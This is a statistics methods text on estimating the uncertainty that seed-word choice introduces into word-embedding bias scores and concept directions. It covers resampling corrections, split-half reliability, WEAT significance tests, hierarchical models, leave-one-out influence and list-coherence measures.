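The analyst multiplies the standard deviation across subsets by $\sqrt{m/(n-m)}$, where $n$ is the number of seed pairs in the list and $m$ is the number in each subset. Jahn-Eimermacher, Klein and Grieser (2025), in *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers*, give the same correction as a factor of $(n-d)/d$ on the variance, where $d=n-m$ is the number of items left out. When each subset omits one pair, the standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is large because such subsets are nearly identical. No correction is needed when each subset contains exactly half the list, because the factor is then one.

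The raw spread of subset means can understate the standard error, as an invented example shows. Eight seed pairs give a target word the scores 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.13. Their mean is 0.05, their standard deviation is 0.079, and the standard error of the mean is $0.079/\sqrt8=0.028$. The means of the 28 possible subsets of six pairs have a standard deviation of only 0.016. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{6/2}=1.73$ gives the standard error of 0.028.

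All 28 subset means are positive. An analyst who reported that "the sign held in every subset" would be telling the truth and giving a false impression, because the mean is less than two standard errors from zero. Even among the 70 subsets of four, where the standard deviation needs no correction, the lowest mean is 0.0025. A subset can include the pair at −0.13 only once. A bootstrap list can include it several times, and so allows for the possibility that another author would have written more pairs like it. About 4% of bootstrap means fall below zero. (How much the result depends on that one pair is a matter for influence scores.)

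The bootstrap standard error here is 0.026, slightly below 0.028 for the reason given earlier. The percentile interval, which covers the middle 95% of the bootstrap means, runs from about −0.01 to 0.09. Hesterberg shows that this interval is too short for small samples. With ten observations from a normal population, it misses the true value 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, and with five observations, 7.7%. He suggests using more extreme percentiles, roughly the 0.6th and 99.4th for eight pairs, which widen the interval here to between −0.03 and 0.10. If the eight pairs came from a pool of only 20, the analyst can also apply the finite-pool correction, multiplying the standard error of 0.028 by $\sqrt{1-8/20}$ to get 0.022.

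### Applying the correction to SentProp

SentProp draws subsets of seven seed words from ten, so the factor is $\sqrt{7/3}\approx1.53$. Hamilton and colleagues present the raw standard deviation across the 50 runs as a measure of confidence, for instance in how positive the word "soft" is in different Reddit communities. Those standard deviations should be about 50% larger to estimate how much the scores would vary with other seed words of the same sort. With 50 runs, each standard deviation is also uncertain by about 10%.

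The factor is only approximate here, because the SentProp score is not a mean over seed words. The method links each word to its nearest neighbours in a graph, starts a random walk from the seed words, and rates other words by how likely the walk is to reach them. At convergence, the vector of ratings $\mathbf p$ satisfies $\mathbf p=\beta T\mathbf p+(1-\beta)\mathbf s$, where $T$ holds the transition weights, $\beta$ is a constant and $\mathbf s$ gives every seed word an equal share. Solving for the ratings gives

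$$\mathbf p=(1-\beta)(I-\beta T)^{-1}\mathbf s$$

This is linear in $\mathbf s$, so the rating from one pole is an average of the ratings that its seed words would give separately, and the factor is exact for that rating. But the final score divides the positive rating by the sum of the positive and negative ratings, and Hamilton and colleagues then standardise it across the vocabulary. Both steps are smooth, so the factor of 1.53 should be close when the spread is small and less reliable when it is large.

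The same reasoning applies to the results in this field. Under formula (2), the dot product $w\cdot d_L$ is a mean over seed pairs, so the correction is exact. For the cosine it is approximate, because the cosine also divides by the length of $d_L$, which changes from subset to subset. A steering effect passes through the whole model and may be further from a mean, though the correction should work reasonably well for a small change in a probability.

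Variability is harder to estimate for results that change in jumps, such as a target word's rank, the median over pairs, or whether the model's top answer changes. Leaving out one item at a time gives inconsistent variance estimates for quantiles such as the median. Shao and Wu (1989) proved in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* that leaving out more items can fix this, but for quantiles the number left out has to grow faster than $\sqrt n$. With eight pairs, that points to leaving out at least three, though a theorem about large samples is only a rough guide for a list this short. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, since Hesterberg finds that it also works poorly for medians of small samples and fails altogether for a maximum.

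### Why split halves are better for comparing directions

Besides the scores, an analyst may want to know how stable the direction itself is. The cosine between a direction built from a subset of the seed list and the full-list direction can overstate this stability, because the full list contains every word in the subset. The two directions would agree to some extent even if the seed pairs had nothing in common.

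To see by how much, write each pair's difference vector as $\delta+e_i$, where $\delta$ is what the pairs share and $e_i$ is particular to pair $i$. Assume that the $e_i$ are unrelated to each other and to $\delta$, and have an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. The cosine between the direction from $m$ pairs and the direction from all $n$ is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|\delta\|^2+\sigma^2/n}{\|\delta\|^2+\sigma^2/m}}$$

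If the pairs share no component, the cosine between the direction from a subset of $m$ pairs and the direction from the full list of $n$ equals $\sqrt{m/n}$. Ten pairs of randomly chosen words would therefore give a cosine of about 0.84 between a subset of seven and the full list, which looks like good stability.

Splitting the list into two halves with no words in common avoids this. The expected cosine between the two halves' directions is about

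$$c=\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+2\sigma^2/n},$$

which is zero for random pairs. The analyst splits the list at random, builds a direction from each half, takes the cosine and averages over many splits, or over all 35 when there are eight pairs. Word families have to stay on one side of the split. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) follows the same principle with sentiment directions built from pairs of messages. Each topic stays in one half, so that a topic on both sides can't inflate the agreement.

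A half-list is noisier than the full list, so $c$ understates how well the full direction would agree with one from another list of the same length and kind. Psychologists have long corrected for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies to scores from two halves of each person's text:

$$c_{\text{full}}=\frac{2c}{1+c}$$

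Under the assumptions above, the formula holds for cosines between directions as well, because substituting $c$ gives $\|\delta\|^2/(\|\delta\|^2+\sigma^2/n)$.

For the ten gender pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the average cosine between the difference vectors of two pairs was 0.5, which corresponds to $\sigma^2=\|\delta\|^2$. The model then predicts a cosine of 0.98 between a subset of seven pairs and the full list, and 0.83 between halves, which the correction raises to 0.91. The corrected figure describes agreement between the full list and ten *other* pairs of the same sort. The subset check would suggest that the direction is uncertain by 11 degrees, when the better estimate is 25 degrees.

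Directions built from activations show similar gaps in real data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a direction to the shared preferences of 941 users. Refitting it on different splits gave an average cosine of 0.86, but fitting it on two halves with no users in common gave 0.37. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) builds emotion directions for a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions disappeared once the directions no longer shared speakers.

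The speech study also shows why a split-half cosine needs a comparison. The anger directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between anger and surprise. For sadness, the split-half cosine exceeded the cosine with the nearest other emotion by 0.58. For a kindness direction, the analyst could also split the seed list for a neighbouring concept such as pleasantness, and compare the direction from half of one list with the direction from half of the other. *From Stories to Features* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 1,036 concept vectors, each built from 500 stories per pole in each half, and finds that every concept is separated from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Half a seed list is far smaller, so directions built from seed words are unlikely to be separated as clearly.

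The split-half figure can also serve as a ceiling for other cosines, since noise alone keeps the cosine between two estimates of the same direction below one. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two different directions with each direction's agreement with itself for this reason. If the directions from two halves of a kindness list have a cosine of 0.6, a cosine of 0.55 between one of them and the direction from half of another author's list is close to the most one could expect.

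Two directions can be similar but give different scores, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues regard an average cosine of 0.5 between pairs as very high for word vectors, yet the gender associated with individual professions still changed from pair to pair. In the study of 941 users, the two halves' directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out data correlated at 0.92, and one half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%). This can happen when the directions differ mainly along dimensions in which the scored items hardly vary. The analyst should therefore report the correlation between the two halves' scores across the target words alongside the cosine.

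### Words outside the list

These procedures draw only from the original list, so they cannot show how the results would change with words outside it. In the eight-pair example, every bootstrap mean must lie between −0.13 and 0.12, even if another author's pairs would have scored −0.30. Similarly, resampling "kind", "caring", "cruel" and "callous" cannot produce "gentle" or "harsh", two of the words that made "strict" count as unkind.

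Resampling also can't detect a bias that all the seed words share. If every pair score is too high by the same amount $b$, every resampled mean is too high by $b$, and the standard deviation doesn't change. This could happen if all the positive seed words were more common than their partners, or if the whole list reflected one author's idea of kindness. Hesterberg gives a parallel from regression. When someone fits a straight line to clearly curved data, the resampled lines scatter evenly around the original line and the bootstrap estimate of bias is zero. A list of near-synonyms is the worst case, because it gives the narrowest spread and covers the least of the concept.

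Resampling the training texts can't fill these gaps. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) describes how to get a 90% interval for a word's projection by retraining the vectors on 20 resampled collections of text and taking the second-lowest and second-highest results. Such an interval can be narrow even if the result depends strongly on the seed words. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) compares resampling documents with a method based on how well the vectors reproduce the word counts they were trained on, and finds that resampling can understate or overstate uncertainty in the vectors themselves. A rare word that many documents use in the same way may look stable although its vector fits the counts poorly, while a word confined to a few documents may look unstable because many resamples leave most of those documents out.

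## Significance tests and hierarchical models with few seed words

Many papers report a p-value, usually from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), instead of the spread of results across seed lists. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) modelled WEAT on a psychological test that times how fast people pair words from two categories, such as flowers and pleasant things. A small p-value from WEAT doesn't show that the result would hold with different seed words, because the test never changes them.

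### What the test shuffles

WEAT takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, of equal size $n$, and two sets of "attribute" words, $A$ and $B$. In one of the original tests, $X$ holds eight mathematical words such as "algebra", $Y$ eight words for the arts such as "poetry", $A$ eight male terms and $B$ eight female terms. The attribute words define the two poles, so they are the seed words. Each target word gets the score

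$$s(w,A,B)=\frac1{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac1{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If every vector is first scaled to length one, this is the dot product of $w$ with the direction from formula (2). The test statistic is the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$. The effect size is the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation $S$ of all $2n$ scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{S}$$

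The permutation test pools the $2n$ target words and splits them in half in every possible way. With eight words a side, there are 12,870 splits. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the original split. Each target word keeps its score, and only its side can change. The text of the 2017 article describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula splits the target words. The manual of a replication package, *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), confirms that the attribute words stay fixed.

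May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, describe how the original code did this. It drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off its tail. That version has a simple formula. Over random divisions, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of $S\sqrt{2/n}$, and the observed difference is $dS$, so

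$$z=d\sqrt{n/2}$$

For mathematics and the arts, *Replication Replication*, a worked example for the same package, recomputes $d$ as 1.055. With $n=8$ this gives $z=2.11$ and a one-sided p-value of 0.017, against a published figure of 0.018. (The documentation of another R function, *test_WEAT*, recommends a two-sided p-value as more conservative.)

The number of seed words doesn't appear in the formula, so two studies with the same $d$ and the same number of target words get the same p-value, even if one used two seed words and the other two hundred. The p-value measures only how often a random division of these target words would produce a gap at least this large with these seed words. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but can't prove that it doesn't, so a large p-value doesn't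 show that the stereotype is absent.

Caliskan and colleagues did change the seed words once. They compared European-American and African-American first names from a hiring experiment, using each of two published lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The list with 25 words per pole gave an effect size of 1.50, and the list with eight gave 1.28. The effect kept the same sign, which is mildly reassuring, but the lists overlap. Six of the eight pleasant words in the short list are also in the long one. An earlier draft prints both lists in full (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016).

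### Averages as data points

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that WEAT treats each target word's score as raw data when it is already an average of cosines. Averages vary less than the individual cosines, so dividing a small difference by the standard deviation of the averages can make it look large. They also complain that the word lists are short and that most studies include no neutral words for comparison.

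To show the danger, they simulated data with no bias. They took two groups of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words, and drew every cosine distance from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.08 (roughly what they had observed among neutral words). They then picked one unusual sample, with a test statistic of 0.39, an effect size of 1.27 and a low permutation p-value. But when they compared the two groups' raw distances to the first attribute set, the 95% interval for the difference was only 0.005 to 0.061 (p = 0.02). For the second set, the interval included zero (p = 0.22). They report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27.

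The 38% can't be right for the effect size defined above. When the two groups don't differ, $d$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.5 for eight words per group. By Chebyshev's inequality, no more than about one sample in six can lie beyond ±1.27, whatever the distribution, and with normal data the share is below 1%. Perhaps the simulation standardised the difference differently. The permutation test itself is sound under their null model, where it gives a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. Testing the two attribute sets separately also makes the comparison unfair, because WEAT's statistic combines both differences and each one alone is weaker evidence.

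Their complaint about the effect size still holds, and the hiring names illustrate it. According to the recomputed statistics, the average gap between the two groups of names was 0.045 with the long seed list and 0.057 with the short one, so the short list gave a larger gap but a smaller effect size. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.030 with the long list and 0.045 with the short one, probably in part because an average over 25 words varies less than an average over eight. An analyst can therefore raise $d$ by lengthening the seed list. A tutorial from the social science institute GESIS, *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, tells beginners to read $d$ like Cohen's $d$, the usual measure in psychology, where 0.8 counts as large. The effect size of 1.055 for mathematics and the arts is large by that standard, but the gap behind it is 0.025 on the cosine scale, so a report should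 give the gap in cosines as well as $d$.

### The Bayesian alternative

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak replace the test with a hierarchical model, meaning one that estimates a value for each word and, at the same time, the distribution from which those values come. Their data points are the single cosine distances between a target word and an attribute word. Every target word has four average distances of its own: to the attributes of its own stereotype, to those of other groups' stereotypes, to neutral words such as "ballpark", and to words for ordinary human characteristics. For the first of these,

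$$a_w\sim\text{Normal}(\bar a,\sigma_a),\qquad \bar a\sim\text{Normal}(1,0.3),\qquad \sigma_a\sim\text{Exponential}(2)$$

and the other three work the same way. Here $\bar a$ is the average across target words and $\sigma_a$ the spread around it. A word with few or erratic distances gets an estimate closer to $\bar a$. The results come as 89% intervals, the narrowest ranges that hold 89% of the probability once the model has seen the data.

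They fitted the model to published word lists for religion, gender and race, using vectors trained on Google News, web text (GloVe) and Reddit. If the vectors contained the stereotypes, a word such as "rabbi" should lie closer to the attributes stereotypically linked to Jews than to those linked to Muslims or Christians. They found no systematic difference of this kind for religion in any of the three sets of vectors, or for race in Google News or GloVe. In Reddit, racial terms were closer to stereotypes of every kind than to the control words, but not clearly closer to their own stereotypes than to the others. Gender looked similar across the list as a whole, with distances in Reddit of around 0.6 to both sexes' stereotypes and around 0.9 to the controls. Some individual gender words, however, were noticeably nearer to their own stereotype.

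The control words are probably the most useful part of the study. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that 44% of the cosines with neutral words were further from zero than 0.14, the average cosine between religious words and stereotypes in the Reddit vectors. Earlier researchers had treated that average as a sign of bias.

Their intervals are wide, but they still leave out part of the uncertainty about the word lists. The model includes an effect for each target word but none for the attribute words. The religion list has only 11 attributes, four of them for Jews ("greedy", "cheap", "hairy", "liberal"). If "hairy" happens to be far from everything, it raises the distance for "rabbi", "synagogue" and "torah" together, and the model treats these as three separate pieces of evidence. The interval for the overall average $\bar a$ will therefore tend to be too narrow, though the estimate for a single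 target word is unaffected because each attribute enters it once.

### A model with a seed effect

The remedy is to give the seed words an effect of their own. Suppose the seed words come in $n$ pairs, and let $y_{ws}=\cos(w,a_s)-\cos(w,b_s)$ be the score of target word $w$ on pair $s$ alone. The average over pairs is exactly WEAT's $s(w,A,B)$. A simple model is

$$y_{ws}=\mu+t_w+b_s+\varepsilon_{ws}$$

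where $\mu$ is the overall average, $t_w$ is how far target word $w$ tends to lie above it, $b_s$ is how far pair $s$ shifts every target word, and $\varepsilon_{ws}$ is what remains. The remainder isn't measurement error, since the embedding table is fixed. It is the particular affinity between one target word and one pair, such as the strong pull of "strict" towards "harsh".

If the three effects are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_t$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$, the average over $m$ target words and $n$ seed pairs has variance

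$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{mn}$$

Adding target words shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. With $\sigma_b=0.08$ and eight seed pairs, the second term alone gives a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt8=0.028$. The table also uses invented values of 0.10 for $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

| Target words | Standard error, 8 seed pairs | Standard error, 32 seed pairs |
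|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| 80 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| 800 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| No limit | 0.028 | 0.014 |

With eight pairs, increasing the number of target words from 80 to 800 barely improves precision. Treating the 6,400 cosine differences from 800 target words and eight pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.002, which is too small by a factor of more than ten. With a single target word, there are no other words to average over, so $b_s$ and $\varepsilon_{ws}$ can't be separated. Their combined spread produced the 0.028 in the earlier eight-pair example.

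Comparing two groups of target words, as WEAT does, removes part of the effect of seed choice. If a seed pair raises every target word's score by the same amount $b_s$, that amount cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The effect doesn't fully cancel if the pair raises one group more than the other. The analyst can measure how much this difference varies by computing the gap between the groups separately for each pair. If these gaps have a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$, the standard error of their average over the $n$ pairs can't fall below $\sigma_g/\sqrt n$, however many target words there are.

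The gender terms in the mathematics and arts test form eight pairs (man–woman, son–daughter and so on), with an average gap of 0.025. If the standard deviation of the gap across pairs were more than 0.03, a t-test over the eight pairs would not be significant at the 5% level. The published p-value of 0.018 would be the same however much the gap varied between pairs.

The replication package includes a cruder method, the function `weat_boot`, which resamples both target sets and both seed sets and returns an interval for the average gap. It samples the two poles separately, so it suits unpaired seed lists.

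### Are seed words a sample?

Psychologists have argued about this since 1973, when the psycholinguist Herbert Clark published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Experimenters would show a few dozen words to a group of people, test whether the effect was consistent across the people, and then draw conclusions about language in general. Clark argued that such a test treats the words as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest, and so supports conclusions about other people but not about other words. WEAT closely parallels these experiments. Caliskan and colleagues note that the "subjects" in their test are words rather than people. These subjects are the target words, and the seed words correspond to the fixed words in Clark's argument.

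Clark proposed combining a test over people, $F_1$, with a test over words, $F_2$:

$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

For mathematics and the arts, an ordinary test over the 16 target words would give $F=5.9$. If a test over the eight seed pairs also gave 5.9, each result would be significant at the 5% level, but the combined value would be 2.95, well below the 4.4 or so needed for significance. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that using $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. But the combined test was very conservative when the words hardly differed from one another.

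Some researchers dispute that the words in a study are a sample. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers had misunderstood Clark's critique in practice. Schuurman (2011) summarises their case in seminar slides: experimenters often select words deliberately and match them across conditions, so the assumption of random, independent sampling is false. They also argue that careful matching removes much of the bias that Clark worried about, and that the test over people is then enough.

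The objection applies even more strongly to seed words. An analyst picks "kind" and "cruel" because they are central to the concept, not at random from a dictionary. There is no population of seed pairs for $\sigma_b$ to describe unless someone has listed the admissible pairs and sampled from them. A claim about the chosen words alone needs no seed term in the variance. Matching also helps, because every target word is compared with the same seed words. But it makes the comparison between target words fair only for that list, and most authors make claims about "kindness" or "gender" rather than about eight pairs.

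The model is still useful if the seed pairs weren't randomly sampled, provided the report explains that the standard error estimates roughly how far the average would move if other defensible pairs vary about as much as these do. The model divides the variation between target words, seed pairs and particular combinations of the two, so the analyst can see where more words would help. For instance, with $\sigma_b=0.08$, reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take at least 64 pairs, however many target words are used. The model also pulls the estimate for an odd pair towards the rest, which makes the analyst less likely to over-interpret one extreme score.

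With eight pairs, though, the estimate of $\sigma_b$ is imprecise. If the seed effects are normal and their observed standard deviation is 0.08, a 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.05 to 0.16, so the floor on the standard error could be anywhere from 0.019 to 0.058. The estimate in a Bayesian version therefore depends on the prior. The exponential prior that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used for their spreads has a mean of 0.5 and is nearly flat between 0.05 and 0.2, so it does little to narrow that range. An analyst who uses it for $\sigma_b$ should also fit the model with a tighter prior and report both results.

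## Leave-one-seed-out influence and coherence within a list

A standard error for the choice of seed words combines the effects of all the pairs, so it can't identify a single pair that causes most of the spread. To find such a pair, the analyst leaves out one pair at a time and recomputes the result.

### Influence scores

For a seed list $L$ and a result $T(L)$, the influence score of pair $i$ is the full-list result minus the result without that pair:

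$$I_i=T(L)-T(L\setminus i)$$

A positive score means that the pair raises the result. When the result is a mean of $n$ pair scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the mean without pair $i$ is $(n\bar x-x_i)/(n-1)$, and so

$$I_i=\frac{x_i-\bar x}{n-1}$$

This is exact for the dot product under formula (2) and approximate for the cosine. In the eight-pair example, the pair at −0.13 has an influence score of −0.18/7 = −0.026, and the largest positive score is 0.010.

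| Pairs left out | Mean | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | −0.016 to 0.116 |
| The lowest (−0.13) | 0.076 | 0.045 to 0.106 |
| The highest (0.12) | 0.040 | −0.034 to 0.114 |
| The five highest | −0.020 | −0.26 to 0.22 |

The interval includes zero with all pairs, but it is well away from zero when the lowest pair is left out. The mean rises, but the standard deviation changes more, falling from 0.079 to 0.033.

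The jackknife, the technique of leaving out one item at a time to estimate uncertainty, combines the influence scores into a standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i\left(I_i-\bar I\right)^2}$$

For a mean, the influence scores average zero and the formula reduces to $s/\sqrt n$, which is 0.028 here. Each pair therefore contributes to the variance in proportion to its squared influence, and the pair at −0.13 contributes 74% of it. If the author wrote the two poles separately, the analyst leaves out single words instead of pairs, computes each pole's variance and adds the two.

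The same algebra applies to the direction. Let $\delta_i=p_i-q_i$ be a pair's difference vector, $\delta_i^{\parallel}$ its extent along $d_L$, and $\delta_i^{\perp}$ the part at right angles to $d_L$. Under formula (2), leaving out pair $i$ rotates the direction by an angle $\theta_i$, where

$$\tan\theta_i=\frac{\|\delta_i^{\perp}\|}{n\|d_L\|-\delta_i^{\parallel}}$$

Omitting a pair whose difference is parallel to the direction doesn't rotate it. As with any comparison between a subset and the full list, small angles aren't evidence that the list is sound, because omitting one of eight pairs of unrelated words would typically rotate the direction by only 21 degrees. The angles are more useful for comparing pairs within a list. Ranking the pairs by angle can give a different order from ranking them by association scores, because a rotation may hardly affect a particular target word.

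The influence score for a steering effect is $E(L)-E(L\setminus i)$, with the prompts and the steering strength held fixed. Eight pairs need nine sets of model runs, far fewer than the 200 suggested for a bootstrap. But the jackknife magnifies any noise in those runs. If the analyst estimates each effect from sampled answers with an independent error of 0.01, that error alone produces a jackknife standard error of about 0.025. Reading the answer probabilities from the model avoids this sampling error.

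### Masking

Influence scores can all be small even though a few related pairs determine the result. Suppose kind–cruel, kinder–crueller and kindest–cruellest give a target word scores of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, while five other pairs give 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, −0.02 and −0.04. The mean is 0.068, and the lowest mean after leaving out any one pair is 0.049. Leaving out all three related pairs lowers the mean to −0.006. Single omissions miss this because two near-copies remain whenever one of the three is left out.

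Statisticians call this masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, describe it as one outlier hiding the impact of another. Adding up the individual influence scores doesn't solve the problem. For the three forms of "kind" they sum to 0.053, which predicts a mean of 0.015 and no change of sign. The true change from removing a set $K$ of $k$ pairs is

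$$\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i\in K}(x_i-\bar x),$$

whereas the sum of the influence scores divides by $n-1$. Huang and colleagues tested several such shortcuts on linear regression and found that methods which add up single influences can miss fragile results in realistic data. A greedy method, which removes the most influential item, reruns the analysis and repeats, was the only one that passed all their tests.

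Seed lists are usually short enough to test every small removal directly. There are only 92 ways to remove one, two or three pairs from a list of eight, and 1,350 from a list of 20. For steering effects, 1,350 sets of model runs might be too many. Greedy removal of three pairs from a list of 20 needs only 57 sets.

Masking also defeats the common rule of discarding anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, because an outlier raises the standard deviation used to judge it. In a list of eight pairs, no score can be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would never remove a pair. Two equal outliers can't be more than about 1.6 standard deviations away.

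One remedy is to leave out whole word families, grouped before seeing the results, which catches related forms such as those of "kind". Another is to search for the worst $k$ seeds, the $k$ pairs whose joint removal changes the result most. This search also catches related pairs that nobody thought to group, such as several words that all suggest softness.

### How many pairs must go

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed this kind of search for economics. They look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change an effect's sign, change its statistical significance, or produce a significant effect of the opposite sign. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing a single observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the average effect on household profit. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

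In the eight-pair example, removing one pair makes the result significant, but the mean becomes negative only after five are removed, and no subset gives a significant negative mean. The sign is therefore fairly robust, although the significance depends on one pair. A report should give the length of the list alongside the number of pairs removed. One pair in eight is 12.5% of the list, so a reversal after removing it is less alarming than one caused by removing a single household from 16,500.

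Longer lists do not cure this fragility. If pair scores are roughly normal, removing the highest fraction $\alpha$ lowers the mean by about

$$s\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $z_\alpha$ the point with a share $\alpha$ of the curve above it. The number of pairs doesn't appear. Take a list of 100 pairs with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Its t statistic is 2.5, yet removing the 14 highest pairs would reverse the sign. With 1,000 pairs the t statistic would be 7.9, and removing the highest 14% would still reverse it. Broderick and colleagues found the same in general: the sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise, does not vanish as the sample grows, and doesn't show up in standard errors.

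They advise researchers to keep fragile results but to treat them as less applicable to somewhat different populations. For seed words, that means limiting the claim to kindness as this list defines it. The worst-$k$ figure is pessimistic by design, because the search picks the pairs whose removal most weakens the result. If at least one pair has the opposite sign from the mean, removing enough of the others will always reverse the result, so the useful figure is how many pairs must be removed to reverse it.

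### Coherence between pairs

Influence scores depend on the target word. An analyst can also ask whether the pairs agree with each other before scoring any target. Boutyline and Johnston (2023) proposed a measure for this, called PairDir, in *Forging Better Axes*. *test_anchors*, the documentation of text2map's function for the measure, describes it as the degree to which the pairs' difference vectors are parallel. As an average cosine, the score of pair $i$ is

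$$r_i=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(p_i-q_i,\;p_j-q_j)$$

and the score of the list, $\bar r$, is the mean of the $r_i$.

The figures in text2map's tutorial fit this formula. The reported average for the soft–hard list, 0.169, is exactly the mean of its eight pair scores. The software also can't be including each pair's cosine of 1 with itself, because then a ninth pair unrelated to the other eight would score at least 1/9, or 0.11. The highest score among the 100 random pairs that the tutorial tried as a ninth was 0.057.

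The first column of figures below comes from the tutorial. The other two follow from it by algebra, assuming formula (3) for the direction.

| Pair | PairDir score | List's PairDir without the pair | Rotation without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 | 0.126 | 11° |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 | 0.139 | 12° |
| softer–harder | 0.229 | 0.148 | 12° |
| supple–tough | 0.192 | 0.161 | 13° |
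| fluffy–firm | 0.144 | 0.177 | 13° |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 | 0.183 | 13° |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 | 0.188 | 14° |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 | 0.226 | 14° |

Delicate–dense fits least well with the other pairs because "dense" isn't the opposite of "delicate". But leaving it out rotates the direction by 14 degrees, only slightly more than leaving out soft–hard, the most typical pair. So a pair with poor coherence may have no unusual influence on the direction.

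The list's PairDir can also be used to predict how well the direction would agree with one built from other pairs of the same sort. Replacing the average correlation with PairDir in the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha gives the approximate expected cosine between two such directions. For the soft–hard list this is 0.62, which is too high because three of the eight pairs are forms of one pair. The tutorial doesn't give the cosines between those three, but if they are equal and lie between 0.5 and 0.8, dropping the two inflected pairs lowers the list's PairDir to between 0.12 and 0.14. With a PairDir of 0.13 and six pairs, the predicted cosine falls to about 0.47.

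PairDir also depends on how the analyst pairs the words, even under formula (2), where the pairing doesn't affect the direction. The software can instead compare every positive word with every negative one, which also works for poles of unequal size. Scores from that option aren't comparable with the usual ones because many of the differences share a word. Two differences with one word in common have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the other words are unrelated. With eight words per pole, this overlap alone would give a score of about 0.11.

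### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Boutyline and Johnston found that PairDir "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy", as quoted in text2map's documentation. This supports using PairDir to compare lists, but it doesn't show that editing a list to raise its PairDir makes the list more accurate.

*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) uses a related measure that has some support from human judgement. The paper starts with 723 axes, each with sets of near-synonymous adjectives at its poles. The method leaves out one adjective at a time, builds the axis from the rest, and takes the cosine between the left-out adjective and that axis. An axis is consistent if the left-out adjectives at both poles fall, on average, on their own side. This is a fairer test than ranking the seed words on a direction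 they helped to build. With GloVe word vectors, only 503 of the axes passed, and the failures often involved spatial opposites such as east and west.

Three student annotators then ranked five ways of building the axes by how well their top-scoring adjectives described categories of occupation. The most consistent method, with an average leave-one-out cosine of 0.133, had the best average rank (1.97), and the least consistent, at 0.084, had the worst (3.58). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the methods also differed in how they scaled the vectors and chose example sentences. The ranking also doesn't test whether more consistent axes are better within a single method, which is what an analyst editing a list needs to know.

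In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025; published in *Sociological Methodology* in 2026) propose a different measure, the anchor reliability coefficient. "Anchor" is their term for a seed word. They simulate a series of documents. The first consists of seed words, and each later one replaces more of them with words from outside the list. They then regress each document's similarity to the direction on its share of seed words. The coefficient is the slope of this regression, and a steep slope means that the direction separates the seed words clearly from the other words.

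The text2map implementation randomly splits the seed words in half for each of 100 runs, building the direction from one half and putting the other half into the documents. The method also works for a concept with a single pole, where PairDir can't be computed. Taylor and colleagues validated the coefficient on words, using dictionaries from experts and crowdworkers, and on expert-annotated social media posts.

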